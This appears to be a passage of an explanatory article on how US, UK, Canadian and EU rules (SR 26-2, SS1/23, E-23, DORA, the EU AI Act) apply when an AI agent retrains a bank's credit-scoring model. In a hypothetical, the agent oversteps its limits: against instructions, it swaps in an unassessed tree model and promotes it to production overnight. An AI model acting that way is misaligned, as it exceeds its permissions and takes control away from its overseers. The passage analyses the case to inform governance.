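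Examiners at the three agencies are already asking banks how they limit agents, approve and track their actions, and shut them down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times based on unnamed sources. These questions may affect many banks before any new rule does.

State agencies also supervise state-chartered banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that these agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group published its own examination framework in September.

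### Self-recalibrating models in Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada have also chosen guidance, but unlike SR 26-2, theirs does not exclude AI. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority issued SS1/23 in 2023 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital. The regulator expects independent validation, and for models that recalibrate themselves it relies mainly on monitoring and controls on model change. The bank has to decide which changes are material enough to need another validation.

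Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect in May 2027 and covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI, and it treats a model's ability to change its own parameters as a reason for closer oversight.

Neither text gives a numerical limit for automatic changes, so the lender would still need its own, such as the 5% limit on changed decisions in its advance plan. An agent that retrains a model from outside also differs from a model that recalibrates itself. If the agent rewrites the training query, a bank that monitors only its models' parameters could miss the change.

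### EU rules on changing a bank's IT systems

If the lender is instead an EU bank, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs changes to its IT systems. DORA is binding law and has applied since January 2025. Article 9 requires banks to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all such changes in a controlled manner.

Article 17 of a 2024 Commission regulation requires the functions that approve a change to be independent of those that request or implement it. The bank must also identify fall-back procedures and who is responsible for aborting a change or recovering from one that fails. It may make emergency changes quickly but must document, reassess and approve them afterwards.

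DORA refers to changes to software, hardware, systems and security parameters. It doesn't mention retraining by agents, but the rules most naturally apply, because moving the alias to version 15 changes what a live system does. If so, the agent must not approve its own candidate, and the lender must know before the release how it would restore version 14. The rule separates functions rather than people, so Anna could claim that she and her agent perform different functions. An auditor should reject that claim, because she would control both sides of the approval.

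A lender without a banking licence may fall outside DORA, depending on what other financial services it provides.

### When the EU AI Act will cover the credit model

The EU AI Act classes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The main duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

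If version 15 goes live in November 2026, these duties will not yet apply. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that companies put into service before the start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 177, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Retraining the same formula in 2028 might therefore leave an older system outside the Act, while switching to a different type of model would probably bring it in. This could give a lender a poor reason to keep an outdated model.

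The lender should assume that the Act applies, though it could also argue that its formula is not an AI system. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression from the definition. Relying on this exception would be risky, because the lender's formula learns its coefficients from past loans and predicts how new applicants will behave, and the Act specifically names credit scoring.

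Because the lender built the model for its own use, it is both the provider, which is responsible for the system's design, and the deployer, which uses it. As provider, it must complete a conformity assessment before putting the system into service. This is a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. For credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside certifier.

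### What counts as a substantial modification

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines it as a change, made after the system goes into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

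Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. This resembles the FDA's predetermined plans for medical devices, except that no authority has to approve the lender's plan.

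Foreseen retraining should be safe whether or not Article 43(4) applies, because the general definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) excludes planned changes to any high-risk system. On a strict reading, Article 43(4) might not protect version 15. Recital 128 describes systems that continue to learn as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and version 14 does not adapt while in use, since the lender trains a separate file and then replaces the old one.

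The Act is less clear about when a change "affects" compliance. Every retraining changes a model's accuracy a little, and accuracy is one of the Act's requirements, so if any difference counted, every unplanned retraining would be a substantial modification. A more workable reading is that a change counts if it could make the earlier assessment unreliable. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. It also refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, which suggests that a change can count without proof of a breach.

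Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline, so the lender should check for a final text before relying on these readings. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose AI models address a different question, which is when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model. This generally happens if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The threshold could matter if the lender extensively retrained the language model behind its payslip reader. It would make little sense for the credit formula, because each retraining repeats the whole training computation.

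### Outcome one: a retraining the lender had planned

In a 2028 variant of the example, the lender has assessed version 14 under the Act. The technical documentation for version 14 includes the advance plan for retraining, and explains why a model within the plan's limits will remain compliant and how the gate will check it.

After a drift alert, the agent trains version 15 under the plan, and the new model stays within every limit. The lender foresaw the change in its initial assessment, so version 15 is not a substantial modification. The lender can promote it without a new assessment, but must keep the technical documentation up to date and continue to monitor the system.

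This result is the same whether a person or an agent makes the change, because Article 3(23) concerns the change itself and what the provider planned.

Suppose the agent submits a candidate that lowers the self-employed approval rate by 8.5 points. This falls outside the plan, so the lender cannot treat the change as foreseen. It must then determine whether the change affects compliance with the Act, which requires providers to examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The lender would need to find out why the rate fell and whether the fall also disadvantages a protected group. If the cause is a real rise in defaults and the rest of the assessment still holds, the candidate may not be a substantial modification. The lender should record that reasoning before releasing the candidate.

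If the lender assesses version 14 in January and writes its retraining plan in March, the plan was not part of the initial assessment. On a cautious reading, the lender should do a new assessment that includes the plan before relying on it.

### Outcome two: a replacement the agent chose

Suppose instead that the documentation describes only retraining. The agent finds that a large collection of decision trees predicts defaults better than the scoring formula. It adds five inputs, trains the new model, registers it as version 15 and moves the alias to it at 2 a.m.

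Version 15 is very likely a substantial modification, even though its purpose is still credit scoring, because the lender did not foresee the change and it probably affects compliance. The documentation now describes the wrong algorithm and inputs and gives the old model's accuracy. Under Article 86, a refused applicant may also be entitled to an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision, which may be harder to give for a model with hundreds of trees than for one with twenty coefficients.

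The lender needed a new conformity assessment before the promotion. It could have done this internally by checking the new documentation, the development process and its quality management system, and would then have had to issue a new declaration of conformity. Annex V requires the declaration to include the name, function and signature of the person signing it, so the agent cannot complete the process alone.

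The agent put an unassessed high-risk system into service by moving the alias first. The lender is still the provider and cannot pass that responsibility to the agent. Fines for breaching providers' duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. Restoring version 14 would end the use of the unassessed model but not undo the breach.

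To avoid this, the lender could name two or three permitted types of model in its documentation, test each at the initial assessment, and set limits on their inputs and results. The agent could then choose among them without making an unforeseen change. A broad clause such as "an agent may choose any model that improves accuracy" is unlikely to be enough, because Annex IV requires a detailed description and measures that keep the system compliant.

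Letting agents edit only the harness, as Akhtyamov proposes, would not remove the problem either. Article 3(23) covers any change to the AI system, so editing an instruction can be a substantial modification even if no weights change.

### If a supplier built version 14

The example so far has assumed that the lender was the provider from the start. If it had bought version 14 from a supplier, the supplier would be the provider and the lender only the deployer. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. The agent's overnight change to a tree model would have this effect, so the lender would take on the provider's duties for version 15.

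Article 25 does not specify whether a company "makes" a modification that its agent carried out against instructions. The lender gave the agent its tools and permissions, so it would be unwise to rely on those instructions as a defence. An authority might consider the lender's precautions when setting a fine.

Once the lender becomes the provider of the modified system, the supplier no longer has that role, but it must still cooperate and supply the information and technical access the lender reasonably needs to comply. Before giving an agent write access, the lender should settle the details in the contract, including which kinds of retraining the supplier has foreseen. If the agent stays within those limits, the lender remains a deployer.

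The supplier, not the lender, makes changes to the payslip reader. If the reader's income figure feeds the credit system, a new language model from the supplier could affect that system's compliance even though the lender did nothing. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, with an exception for many free and open-source tools. The lender should use this agreement to secure notice of updates and enough time to test them.

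### Logs, oversight and quality management

The middle column of the table summarises the statute. The right-hand column is an interpretation for the lender.

| Provision | What the AI Act requires | Meaning for version 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically, including those relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications | Each decision should identify the release bundle that made it |
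| Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | Six months is too short to judge defaults |
| Article 14 | People must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it | Staff must be able to suspend version 15, but the article does not require them to approve its release |
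| Article 17 | Providers need a quality management system with procedures for testing and for managing modifications | The lender's procedures should cover changes that an agent proposes or makes |

Article 12 concerns the credit system's own logs and may not cover the agent's training session, because the agent is a tool for developing the system and not necessarily part of it. Article 17 is a better basis for recording the agent's query, its failed candidates and the approval of version 15, since it covers record-keeping and the management of modifications. The Act also requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes into service.

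The Act requires lenders to keep logs for at least six months. The applicant who was refused on 12 November complained in March, within that period. If she had waited until June, a lender that deleted its logs as early as the Act allows could not have shown her which model version made the decision. Financial institutions must keep these logs as part of the records required by financial services law, which may impose a longer period.

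Article 14 requires human oversight while the system is in use. The provider must design the system so that its overseers can remain aware of automation bias and can disregard or reverse its output. Letting an underwriter overturn a refusal may satisfy part of this requirement, even if nobody reviewed the model before its release. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, so this rule does not apply to version 15.

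Article 17 of the AI Act has an exception for financial institutions that are subject to EU rules on internal governance. Institutions that follow those rules are treated as meeting most of the Act's quality management requirements, including the one for procedures to manage modifications. They must still meet the Act's requirements on risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. Much of an EU bank's practical change control will therefore come from financial regulation, including DORA.

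The AI Act requires a provider to correct, withdraw or disable a system that does not comply, and mentions backup plans as one way to make systems robust, but it does not require the lender to keep version 14 ready for rollback. DORA's rules on fall-back procedures come closer to requiring this, because the bank must decide before a change how it will recover if the change fails.
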